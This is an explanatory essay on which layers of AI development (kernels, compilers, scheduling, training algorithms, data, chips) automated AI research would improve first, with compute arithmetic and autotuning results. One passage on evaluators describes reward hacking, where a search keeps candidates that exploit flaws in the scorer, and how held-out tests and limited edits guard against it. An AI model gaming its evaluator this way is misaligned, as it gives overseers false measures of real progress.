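# Where the first gains from automated AI research would likely land

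## How AI progress is measured and the layers it comes from

AI research and development is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. It includes collecting data, developing algorithms and training procedures, designing and manufacturing better hardware, and making tools for models to use (Toner, Beers and colleagues, *When AI Builds AI*, 2026). AI systems now do a good deal of this work. If they do more of it, which part will improve first?

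In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development but ran none of it fully autonomously, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that "led" means Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised, and that Claude itself rated the tasks, about 15,000 of them sampled from company records. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents (AI systems that carry out work in many steps) at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday.

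Those figures are shares of labour, and they don't show where the improvement goes. The labour is uneven, with high-level planning making up a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents wrote while technical help and the monitoring of training runs grew. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's November figures, in which agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. According to Globaia's summary, the evaluator METR estimated a doubling of Anthropic's pace. An overall speed doesn't show where the improvement goes either, so locating a gain requires breaking progress into parts.

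### From chips to effective compute

The usual unit for the computing that goes into a model is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Four quantities fix how many FLOP a training run performs, and a fifth converts that total into something closer to capability:

effective compute = number of chips × peak rate × utilisation × time × algorithmic and data efficiency

The peak rate is the number of FLOP per second a chip would perform if its arithmetic units never paused. Utilisation is the share of that rate that a real workload achieves. Efficiency is a ratio relative to an older baseline training recipe, which has an efficiency of 1. A recipe that reaches the same capability with a third of the FLOP has an efficiency of 3.

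A hypothetical training run uses 10,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP per second. That is close to the peak rate of Nvidia's H100, which is about 9.89 × 10^14 on 16-bit numbers according to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*. The chips have a combined peak of 10^19 FLOP per second, and at 40% utilisation they perform 4 × 10^18. Over ninety days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the run uses roughly 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. This is its physical compute, the measure used in laws with training-compute thresholds. Multiplying it by an efficiency of 3 gives an effective compute of 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

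Because the factors multiply, a 10% improvement in any one of them improves the result by 10%. The peak rate, however, depends on the kind of matrix. Nvidia's specification sheet lists 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP per second for the H100, but with an asterisk, because the chip reaches that speed only on matrices that have zeros in a regular pattern. For ordinary matrices, the peak is half that. Dividing by the larger number therefore halves the reported utilisation for the same run.

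### The hardware and the software that runs on it

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that performs thousands of arithmetic operations at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but they also suit neural networks, whose computation is mostly multiplying large matrices. Google's TPU (tensor processing unit) is another type of chip used for neural networks.

A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, sit in high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips right beside the processor. Each weight has to move from memory to the processor's arithmetic units before it can be used, and the H100 can move 3.35 trillion bytes per second this way. Large models also spread over many chips, which exchange results over an interconnect. Nvidia's NVLink joins GPUs that sit close together, and InfiniBand joins servers across a data centre. These links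 carry far less data per second than the path to memory. In one of the textbook's examples, a TPU reads 820 billion bytes per second from its memory and sends 45 billion to its neighbour.

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the chip, such as a matrix multiplication. Training a model means running a long sequence of kernels repeatedly. A compiler translates the code that people write into instructions for a particular chip. It also chooses the order of the operations, which of them to merge into a single kernel, and where to keep data between operations. The scheduler sits above both and is the software that decides which jobs run on which machines.

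### The roofline

Two kernels on one chip can differ in speed by a factor of several hundred without either of them containing a mistake. The explanation lies in how much arithmetic each performs per byte it moves, a ratio that engineers call arithmetic intensity. The slides of ATPESC (2026), a supercomputing course at Argonne National Laboratory, give the rule in one line:

attainable speed = the lower of (peak rate) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

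The graph of speed against intensity slopes upward and then goes flat, which is why it is called a roofline. It levels off where intensity equals the peak rate divided by the bandwidth, which is a little under 300 FLOP per byte for the H100.

Suppose a layer of a model consists of a weight matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns. At two bytes per number, the matrix takes up about 134 million bytes. To process a single token, which is a word or a piece of one, the H100 has to perform about 134 million FLOP. The arithmetic would take 0.14 microseconds, but fetching the matrix from memory takes 40 microseconds, so the operation is memory-bound. Its intensity is about 1 FLOP per byte, and the chip cannot exceed a third of one per cent of its peak rate however well someone writes the kernel.

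Now suppose the model processes 1,024 tokens together. The chip fetches the matrix once and applies it to all of them. The arithmetic takes about 139 microseconds and the data movement about 50, most of which can overlap with the arithmetic. The intensity is now 819 and the operation is compute-bound, so faster memory would not help. Processing all 1,024 tokens takes about three and a half times as long as processing one.

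The general formula for multiplying a batch of B tokens, each a list of D numbers, by a matrix of D × F weights is

intensity = BDF / (BD + DF + BF)

which comes to roughly B when B is small beside D and F. As How To Scale Your Model puts it in a rule of thumb, a 16-bit matrix multiplication becomes compute-bound above about 240 tokens per copy of the weights on a TPU, and nearer 300 on a GPU. Training usually clears that bar easily. A model that writes a reply for one user, token by token, falls far below it, which is why companies that serve models put many users' requests into one batch.

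Some operations stay memory-bound at any size. A dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers pairwise and adds up the results, has an intensity of one half however long the lists are. Multiplying each item in a batch by its own matrix has an intensity of about 2 with 8-bit numbers, regardless of batch size. Moving fewer bytes raises intensity. If a TPU stores the weights in 8 bits but still computes in 16, the threshold drops from 240 tokens to 120.

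Modular's *Understanding GPU Performance* notes that the same reasoning applies to a cluster of chips, with link bandwidth in place of memory bandwidth. Suppose two TPUs split a matrix multiplication along the shared dimension D. Each does half the arithmetic, then sends its partial sums to the other. At 45 billion bytes per second, the pair is compute-bound only if D exceeds about 8,755, regardless of the number of tokens. With narrower layers, both chips would be idle for part of every step.

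A roofline is an upper limit, and real kernels fall short of it. The cloud company Modal points out that the diagram leaves out latencies, the fixed delays before data starts to arrive. H100s usually reach only 80–85% of their stated peak even on favourable work, while TPUs get closer to 95%. Modal also observes that memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic, which has moved the corner of the roofline to the right. The same code can therefore be compute-bound on an old chip and memory-bound on a new one.

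### The efficiency factor

Everything so far concerns how many FLOP a run performs. What a model learns from those FLOP depends on the algorithms and the data, whose contribution is much harder to measure.

Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a grader (often automatic) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Because the model has to generate its attempts one token at a time, reinforcement learning spends more of its time limited by memory bandwidth than pretraining does.

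Anson Ho, in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, defines the compute-efficiency gain of a software improvement as the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed to reach a given capability. "Software" here includes data as well as algorithms. To estimate the gain from past models, researchers need each model's training compute, capability and release date, but companies often keep the training compute secret. One method is to pick a level of capability and track how the compute used to train models at that level falls over time, but this can give wildly wrong estimates when there are few data points. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated to a year, that gain would be 5^12, or about 244 million-fold. The other method is to fit a statistical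 model to compute, capability and time together, which may require the plainly false assumption that every company's software is equally good at any given date.

The estimates Ho collected range from about 1.1× to 300× a year, including error bars. Ho's best guess is around 10× a year across all stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. That is a very wide interval for the factor that may matter most. The figures for reinforcement learning are the least reliable because so little is public about how much compute goes into it.

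Efficiency is also hard to treat as a plain multiplier because some gains change with the size of the run. The paper *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Ho discusses, compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older one called the LSTM. The transformer's compute-efficiency gain was 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. With gains like this, buying more chips raises the efficiency factor too, so a researcher who credits the whole rise to new ideas will overrate them. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, also distorts the accounting, because the usual count leaves out the FLOP that went into the larger model.

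One common measure of AI capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the growing use of reinforcement learning. A single score can hide differences between areas. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on the index by 166 to 164 but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

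### Which work raises which factor

| Work | Factor | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels, compilers, scheduling | Utilisation | Chips move fewer bytes per FLOP and stand idle less |
| Chip layout; co-design of chips, memory and networks | Peak rate, or the share of it that software can use | More arithmetic per chip, or a roofline whose corner lies further left |
| Training algorithms and architectures | Efficiency | The model needs fewer FLOP for the same capability |
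| Training data | Efficiency | Each FLOP teaches the model more |

The number of chips and the length of the run depend mainly on money and willingness to wait, so the table has no row for them. The hardware row has two entries because a chip can improve without a higher peak FLOP per second. Doubling an H100's memory bandwidth would leave its peak unchanged, but every operation limited by bandwidth could run up to twice as fast, and the corner of the chip's roofline would move from about 295 FLOP per byte to 148.

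A gain in one row can also cause a loss in another. For example, a new architecture might halve the FLOP a model needs but replace large matrix multiplications with memory-bound operations. If utilisation fell from 40% to 25% as a result, the twofold saving in FLOP would shrink to a 1.25× saving in chip-hours, which is the saving that matters to whoever pays for the data centre.

The rows also differ in how much they can still improve. Utilisation cannot pass 100%, so the run of 10,000 chips at 40% could gain at most a factor of 2.5, or about 2 if H100s top out at 80–85% of peak. Efficiency has no comparable known ceiling. Even at the low end of Ho's range, where efficiency doubles every year, one year of progress would nearly match the most that better kernels and scheduling could add to that run on those chips. However, some of that doubling would come from larger runs, which automated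 research cannot supply by itself.

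## What decides which layer automated research improves first

Automated research on every layer uses some version of the same loop, in which a language model proposes changes and a program scores them. How soon the loop improves a layer depends heavily on the scoring program, so the layer with the most room for improvement won't necessarily improve first.

### The search loop

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, makes a good example because its users have applied it to kernels, data-centre scheduling and chip circuits alike. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the method. An engineer supplies a working program, which can be crude, and marks the parts that the system may change. The engineer also writes an evaluator, a function that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

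1. It picks a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from those programs, their scores and any background the engineer has added.
3. A language model replies with an edit, usually a passage to find and a passage to put in its place.
4. The system applies the edit and runs the evaluator on the result.
5. The new program goes into the database with its scores.

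Better programs tend to become parents, so improvements accumulate, a process that *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares to natural selection. The database also keeps some variety, because a search that only edits the current best program can get stuck. One of AlphaEvolve's new methods for multiplying matrices took 15 successive edits. When Novikov and colleagues turned off evolution and gave the model the same starting program each time, the results got significantly worse.

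The model doesn't have to be reliable for this to work. If 99 out of 100 edits break the program, the evaluator discards them and the search has wasted only some computing time.

### A cheap, fast evaluator that is hard to fool

The speed of the evaluator limits how many ideas a search can try. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* caps a run at 100,000 programs, 30 in progress at once and seven days in total. Thirty slots over seven days come to 5,040 hours, so a search that tried all 100,000 programs would have about three minutes for each, including the time the model takes to write it. If each evaluation took a day, the run could test at most 210 programs, and if each required a three-month training run, it could not finish any.

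Engineers can save time by testing in stages. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends checking a candidate's syntax and structure before running it, then verifying it, and only then measuring how good it is. Scores should also give partial credit where possible. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* explains that a program that passes four tests out of five is closer to correct than one that passes none, which a bare pass or fail would hide.

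AlphaEvolve can use slower tests than its predecessor, FunSearch, because it needs only thousands of attempts rather than millions. FunSearch's evaluator had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor, while AlphaEvolve can use around 100 compute-hours per attempt. That is plenty for timing a kernel at full size on the real chip, but very little for testing a training algorithm. A training run on 10,000 chips for ninety days takes 21.6 million chip-hours, so a test of 100 chip-hours would be about 216,000 times smaller than the run it was meant to predict. Such a test would often miss gains that depend on scale, since these can be small or absent in small runs.

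Noise makes the problem worse. Suppose the scores of identical small training runs vary with a standard deviation of 1%, and a new idea improves the score by 0.5%. A researcher would need about 32 runs with the idea and 32 without it before the difference was two standard errors above zero. An improvement half that size would take about 128 of each. By contrast, timing a kernel 32 times usually takes less than a second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists bottlenecks that benchmarks of AI research leave out, including the long time it takes to learn whether an algorithmic improvement worked.

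A large search can also pick ideas that only appear to work. With the same 1% noise, the best of 1,000 ideas with no real effect would look about 3.2% better than the baseline. Reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator instead of doing the task, is a related danger because the search keeps whatever scores well. Novikov and colleagues reduced both risks by testing on cases the search hadn't seen and by limiting what it could change. In scheduling, for example, AlphaEvolve's code could only rank machines that Google's scheduler had already found able to run a job. A bad ranking would waste capacity, but it couldn't send a job to a machine unable to run it.

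Someone has to write the evaluator, which can take the most work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. Evaluators for kernels are easier to write because engineers already know what the output should be and can time the code directly.

### How much of a local gain survives

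A good evaluator doesn't help much if the component it tests is a small part of the whole. Amdahl's law gives the relationship. Let f be the share of total time that a component takes and s the factor by which someone speeds it up. If the original total is 1, the rest of the system still takes 1 − f and the improved component takes f/s, so

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a component accounts for 20% of training time, doubling its speed makes training 1 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 1.11, times as fast. Even if the component took no time, training would be only 1.25 times as fast. If a component accounts for 80% of the time, making it 25% faster gives 1 / (0.2 + 0.64), or about 1.19, a larger gain than doubling the speed of the smaller component. AlphaEvolve's 23% speedup of one kernel cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%, which implies that the kernel took up about 5%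 of training time.

The law also applies to research. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes that half ten times faster, the whole project goes 1.8 times faster, and more than 90% of the remaining time is spent on everything else. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human code review has become the new bottleneck, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

### Deployment lag

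Automated research is likely to improve a layer sooner if its findings can be put to use quickly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that companies can use improved AI systems in research almost immediately, whereas hardware improvements typically require years of manufacturing and construction. AlphaEvolve's results fit this pattern. When Google DeepMind announced the system in May 2025 (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025), its scheduling rule had been in production for over a year and was recovering 0.7% of Google's computing resources, while its circuit change was planned for an upcoming TPU and not yet in use.

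Some software improvements don't take effect almost immediately, though. A new architecture or pretraining dataset can't help until a company trains a model with it, and Chan and colleagues put the longest training runs at three months or more. A company can shorten the wait by improving an existing model through post-training, which covers fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and anything else done after pretraining. It is unclear how far that can go.

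### Soonest and largest are different questions

A company might find two improvements today: a scheduling fix that will save 1% of its compute starting in one month, and a chip design that will save 20% starting in thirty months. A year from now, the fix will have been saving compute for eleven months and the chip will have saved nothing. But the chip's total savings will overtake the fix's about six weeks after it arrives. The fix therefore ranks first over the next year, and the chip ranks first over the next five.

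That comparison covers only a search that stops after one fix. If the search found another 1% every month, the savings would compound to 26% by month thirty, more than the saving from the chip. A short lag therefore brings the first gain forward and leaves time for more. Whether there are thirty such fixes depends on headroom, the gap between the layer's current performance and the best it could reach.

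Automated research therefore produces early gains where evaluation is cheap, fast and hard to game, where the component has room to improve and accounts for a large share of total cost, and where improvements can be deployed quickly. The table covers the two conditions that concern time, evaluation speed and deployment lag. Its hardware figures draw partly on *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Entries without a source follow from how the work is done.

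| Path | Testing one idea | Getting a finished idea into use |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels and compilers | Run and time it on a real chip; a whole search takes days (Novikov and colleagues) | Next software update or training run |
| Data-centre scheduling | Simulate it on records of past workloads (Novikov and colleagues) | A software rollout, with no new model or chip |
| Post-training | Short training run, then tests | Days to months (Forethought) |
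| Training algorithms and architectures | Hours for a small run; a long time to be sure (*International AI Safety Report 2026*) | Next large training run, which can take three months or more (Chan and colleagues) |
| Pretraining data | Train a small model on it, then test the model | About three months of training (Forethought) |
| Circuits and chip layout | Software checks of function, power and area; engineers iterate for months (Novikov and colleagues) | Many months to make the chips (Forethought), after a design process that often spans years (Novikov and colleagues) |
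| Memory and interconnect | Simulation, then physical experiments (Forethought) | Months to adapt factories, then many months to make the chips (Forethought) |

A circuit edit can be tested fairly quickly but involves a very long wait. A new training algorithm involves a shorter wait, but its test is slow and noisy. Kernels and scheduling have quick, reliable tests and short waits.

### Forethought's three feedback loops

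Forethought divides AI progress into three possible feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and post-training, and the better models then do more of this work. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research done by companies such as Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the toolmaker ASML, so that existing factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips.

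Forethought expects automation to reach software first, then chip research, then chip production. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can observe their own workflows and generate the data they need to automate them. Chip research requires physical experiments and depends more on specialist knowledge that passes from master to apprentice, mostly outside the AI companies. Chip production also needs advanced robotics, and a new factory takes years to build.

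Forethought estimates that software also has the most headroom. It could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before reaching physical limits, compared with 6 for chip technology and 5 for chip production using energy captured on Earth. The software estimate is shaky. Forethought assumes that the first AI to match top human experts takes 10^29 FLOP to train, about five orders of magnitude more than the 10^24 used in a human's lifetime of learning, and guesses that software could become another seven orders of magnitude more efficient than the brain. Only about 2 of the 6 orders of magnitude for chip technology are possible within the current way of making chips, so most of that gain is less immediate.

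A given increase in research effort might improve chips more than software, though the gains would come later. According to Forethought, each doubling of hardware research has historically produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar, although the figure for research labour alone would be lower. For software, its central estimate is 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of research labour, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

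The three loops are too coarse to show which kind of software improves first. Forethought puts data, architectures and post-training in one loop and describes its main lag as the three months it takes to train a new model. That lag applies to a new architecture but not to a kernel or a scheduling rule, which can be deployed without training a new model. The chip technology loop also mixes circuit edits, which software can check, with new kinds of memory, which someone has to make and measure.

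A finer division of the work gives each type of task, such as fixing bugs, tuning kernels, laying out chips, cleaning data or inventing algorithms, its own S-curve. Each curve plots the resulting improvement against AI's skill at the task. It is flat at first, when models are too weak to help, then steep, then flat again as the good ideas run out. Progress would be fastest when many tasks reached the steep part together. The curves separate a model's skill from the room left for improvement, a distinction the three loops tend to blur. But nobody has measured the curves, and they leave out deployment lag. AI could be on the steep part of the curve for chip layout for two years before any data centre held the resulting chips.

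### What researchers expect

Several groups have asked AI researchers which of their tasks automation would speed up. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for *Automation of AI R&D*. They thought writing prototype code, debugging, and monitoring training runs would be easier to automate than planning research directions and interpreting results. They considered debugging easier partly because a fix is easy to verify. OpenAI's November figures for agents that check training runs fit the prediction about monitoring.

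Owen's interviewees were less sure about performance engineering, which includes making code use less compute and memory. They disagreed about whether AI could reason well and reliably enough to do it. Yet Google already had AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule in production when Owen's report came out in August 2024, and the kernel results followed within nine months. The interviewees were mostly judging assistants and agents that a researcher might hand a task to, where a wrong answer wastes the researcher's time. A search loop with a good evaluator can discard wrong answers without taking up much of that time.

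For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast. One said that a major project would go 50% faster, and another said ten times faster. With so much labour, the time spent on thinking and coding would shrink to almost nothing. By Amdahl's law, the first answer therefore implies that this work made up only a third of the project's original time, and the second implies about 90%. The rest is largely the time that experiments take to run.

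The interviews give little help in ranking the layers. One researcher estimated a 2× gain from each of lower-precision arithmetic, architecture, data curation and optimisers (the rules by which training adjusts a model's weights). The identical round numbers suggest that the researcher didn't know how the gains would differ. A more useful remark was that fine-tuning takes only a small fraction of compute and is limited more by a shortage of talent than of chips. If that is still true, post-training should improve early once AI labour is cheap.

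Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed a larger group of 25 in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a path from AI that helps with programming to AI that makes scientific discoveries. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder. Two of the 25 instead said that models can already produce plenty of ideas, and that the hard part is telling the good ones from the bad. This is the evaluator problem again, and it explains the general pattern in the interviews better than a shortage of creativity does. The sample wasn't random, and only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part.

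### Has the easy work already been done?

Work that a machine can easily check is also easy for people to improve. Engineers have timed kernels and tuned compilers for decades, often with automatic search, so automated research may arrive first where there is the least left to find. One of Forethought's interviewees said that companies already use their GPUs very efficiently, especially in large experiments. AlphaEvolve's circuit change also supports this objection. It removed some unnecessary bits, but Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary software used later in chip design found the same improvement independently.

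However, AlphaEvolve has found large gains in code that experts and compilers had already optimised, including a 32% speedup of one attention kernel, the code for the step where a model relates each token to the others. People often call code "fully optimised" when further improvements are no longer worth an engineer's time. Automation can make those improvements worthwhile by reducing the time they take. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve cut the work of tuning a kernel from several months to days, although Google DeepMind's announcement says the work had previously taken weeks. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported finding better rules for managing a cache, a small store of fast memory, in two days, where earlier efforts had taken people months.

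At those prices, a company can afford to tune the kernels it used to neglect. Suppose 100 minor kernels each take up 0.3% of training time. None would justify months of an expert's attention, but together they take up 30%. If a search made all of them 1.2 times as fast, training as a whole would speed up by a factor of 1 / (0.7 + 0.25), or about 1.05. That speedup is worthwhile at the scale of a large data centre, and it could arrive within weeks.

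New chips and architectures also keep creating untuned code, which restores some room for improvement. Utilisation still has a ceiling, so the objection is stronger against the claim that kernels will bring the largest gains than against the claim that they will bring the earliest ones.

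## Compiler autotuning and data-centre scheduling

Compilers are a good place to check whether the easy gains have already been found, because engineers ran automatic searches for faster compiled code years before language models could help.

### What a compiler chooses

A machine-learning compiler takes a description of a calculation, such as "multiply these two matrices, then add this list of numbers". The description specifies the result but leaves the compiler many ways to compute it.

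One choice is the size of the tile, a block of a matrix small enough to fit in the chip's fast memory. To compute one number in the product of two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, a chip needs a row of the first and a column of the second, or 2,048 numbers. Fetching them separately for each of the million or so results would take about 2.1 billion reads. If the chip works on a 32 × 32 tile of results at once, it uses each number it fetches for 32 results, and the total drops to 67 million reads. Larger tiles reduce the reads further, as long as they fit in the fast memory.

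Loop order determines which tile is processed next, and so whether its data is still in fast memory. Fusion merges operations into one kernel, which avoids writing intermediate results to main memory and reading them back. Memory placement determines which data is kept in the limited fast memory. These choices interact because a larger tile leaves less room for a fused operation's data.

The options for that single matrix multiplication add up quickly. On ordinary processors, Zheng, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Ansor*, split the rows and the columns of the result into four levels of tiles each, and the dimension that the two matrices share into two levels. Because 1,024 is 2^10, splitting it into four levels means distributing ten factors of 2 among four places, which gives 286 possibilities. Splitting it into two levels gives 11. So there are

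286 × 286 × 11 = 899,756 tilings

Each tiling produces ten nested loops. Ansor keeps their order fixed, but a compiler that could interleave them, keeping each dimension's own loops in sequence, would have 10! / (4! × 4! × 2!) = 3,150 possible orders. Across all tilings, that makes about 2.8 billion programs, although some are duplicates because a loop of length 1 does nothing. At one second each, testing every tiling would take ten days and testing every program about 90 years. Fusion makes the space far larger. *A Learned Performance Model for Tensor Processing Units* (Kaufman, Phothilimthana and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of ways to fuse one program in XLA, Google's machine-learning compiler, at up to 2^40,000.

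An expert could rule out most of these options, but the best one changes with the shape of the matrices and with the chip. Even ResNet-50, a fairly small image-recognition model, has 29 distinct pieces to tune. By default, XLA picks tile sizes with a hand-written formula. Much like a roofline model, the formula estimates the time for moving data and the time for arithmetic, then takes the longer of the two. It works well, according to Kaufman and colleagues, but it misses some of the chip's behaviour and has to be reworked for every hardware generation.

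### Searching with a learned cost model

Autotuning replaces the formula with a search. Timing every candidate on a real chip would be accurate but slow, so the tuner also trains a small model to predict which candidates will be fast. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Optimize Tensor Programs*, built such a tuner, AutoTVM, for the open-source compiler TVM. Ansor, its successor, works as follows:

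1. It samples complete schedules at random. A schedule is one full set of choices about tiles, loops and the rest.
2. It mutates and combines the more promising schedules, and the cost model scores thousands of variants in seconds.
3. It compiles the few with the best predictions and times them on the chip.
4. It retrains the cost model on the new timings and goes back to step 1, keeping the best schedules.

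The predictions can be fairly rough because the final choice is based on measured times. In a test on 5,000 programs, Ansor's cost model ordered 85% of pairs correctly, and its top 30 included about 62% of the true top 30. Compiling and running one candidate takes a few seconds, and 1,000 trials are typically enough for one operation. Ansor uses only rewrites that preserve the calculation, so the search can't select a fast program that computes the wrong thing.

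### What search gained before language models

Halide, a language for image processing, established the separation between a calculation and its schedule in 2013, according to *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026). *Learning to Optimize Halide with Tree Search and Random Programs* (Adams, Ma and colleagues, 2019) described the first automatic scheduler to outperform human experts significantly on average. Google built a tuner for XLA, and the tuner's results appear in the abstract of an invited talk at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Google then extended the tuner to its whole fleet of TPUs. *CATWILD* (Cano, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting system after five years of development and use.

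| Tuner | Speedup | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| AutoTVM (Chen and colleagues) | 1.2× to 3.8× on whole models | Existing frameworks |
| Halide's 2019 scheduler (Adams and colleagues) | Almost 2× on average | Halide's previous scheduler |
| Ansor (Zheng and colleagues) | Up to 3.8× on an Intel processor, 2.6× on an ARM processor, 1.7× on an Nvidia GPU | The best alternative for each model |
| XLA tuner on 150 models (NeurIPS) | 5% on average, up to 2.4× | XLA's defaults |
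| CATWILD (Cano and colleagues) | Averages of 5–15% on whole programs and 10–25% on single operations | XLA's defaults |

The later gains are smaller largely because the baselines are stronger. Ansor did best on unusual shapes and small batches, which the chip makers' own libraries had neglected. Its GPU tests used 32-bit numbers, and it made poor use of Tensor Cores, the units that multiply matrices on Nvidia's chips. Its 1.7× speedup is therefore weak evidence about training a large language model today. The gains also depend on which models are tuned. *TpuGraphs* (Phothilimthana, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2023) reports speedups of 10–20% on advanced models that served substantial traffic at Google, well above the 5% average across 150 models.

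CATWILD gives the best idea of what autotuning is worth to a large company. It tunes workloads that make up about 70% of the chip-time Google uses for TPU training each day. If all of them ran 10% faster, Google could do the same training with about 6% fewer chips. The real saving is probably lower, because some jobs don't use the settings found for them. The speedups for whole programs are also estimates from a single-chip simulator, whose average error was between 2% and 5% on four kinds of TPU. Even so, Cano and colleagues estimate that the tuning saves 8 to 30 times what it costs.

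At first, new settings took one to three weeks or more to reach a job because users had to update their programs. Letting jobs fetch settings while running cut the lag to two or three days, but it made results harder to reproduce, and some users opted out. A new tile size can also change results slightly, because it changes the order in which a chip adds numbers and therefore the rounding errors. In one case, four changes of a kind that might each reduce accuracy by 2% together reduced it by 20%. The tuner's automatic checks can't catch every such error, so the owners of critical models run their own quality tests before accepting new settings.

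### What language models added

Some newer systems keep the old search but change how it finds candidates. *REASONING COMPILER* (2025) gives a language model the current schedule, its predicted performance and the changes that led to it, then prompts it to propose the next ones. *How to Train Your Little Dragon* (2026) trains a small language model to write and refine whole schedules, whereas earlier systems of this type used the model without further training.

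Ordinary autotuning has to start again whenever the shape of a matrix changes, which interrupts researchers' work. AlphaEvolve instead produced a rule that picks a tile size for any shape, using half of a set of real shapes for the search and the other half as a test. The rule gave an average speedup of 23% over one written by experts. A full autotuning search for each shape might have found much of the same gain, but with far more waiting.

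Language models can also edit code that conventional tuners can't. AlphaEvolve sped up an attention kernel by 32% by changing intermediate code that XLA had already optimised and that engineers normally read only for debugging. It also made the code that prepares the kernel's inputs and processes its outputs 15% faster. Novikov and colleagues tested every edit on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

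### Little headroom, or too narrow a search?

The smaller gains of recent years could mean that compiled code is close to the best possible, or that the tuners had too few options to choose from. The forecast depends on which is true, because a language model can add options but can't raise a chip's limits.

Zheng and colleagues' tests of Ansor support the second explanation. When they restricted it to roughly the options in older, hand-written templates, its final programs were slower than those from any other version they tried. Even random sampling from the full space eventually beat a guided search of the restricted one. Ilbeyi, Roune and colleagues (2021), in *A Flexible Approach to Autotuning Multi-Pass Machine Learning Compilers*, identify another restriction, which is that earlier tools cut a program into pieces and searched each separately. CATWILD's results suggest that this approach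 missed substantial savings, since 80% of CATWILD's savings come from settings that apply to a whole program and only about 20% from tile sizes.

Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test with a language model in *Magellan*. They used AlphaEvolve to rewrite decision rules inside LLVM, a widely used compiler for ordinary software. One rule controls inlining, which replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. In the first version, the model could only combine 38 measurements that engineers had defined in advance. The resulting rule made a large program 4.27% smaller than LLVM's own rule did, and then progress stopped. In the second version, the model could use any information the compiler had about the code. It started from a worse position but reached 5.23% in the same amount of time, a day and a half.

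Making programs faster proved much harder than making them smaller. A search with Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped improving while its best rule still produced code 2.4% slower than LLVM's hand-tuned inlining rule did. The newer Gemini 3 Pro, also starting from scratch, failed to beat LLVM after about a week. When it started from the older model's best rule, it beat LLVM by 0.61% on the same program that the search had used for scoring. Either better inlining can add little speed, or the search can't find the gains because its test is noisy and slow, since it requires rebuilding and running a large program.

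Magellan's advantage over earlier machine learning was also small. Its rule reduced the size of more than ten of Google's production programs by 8.79% on average, against 8.52% for a neural network trained about two years earlier. But the rule is much easier to maintain, at 143 lines of readable code, and compilers can use it without including a neural network. The search went fastest when the language model wrote the structure of a rule and a conventional autotuner set the numbers in it. With this combination, the size reduction passed 5% in about five hours, and the share of candidates that failed fell from over 65% to 13%.

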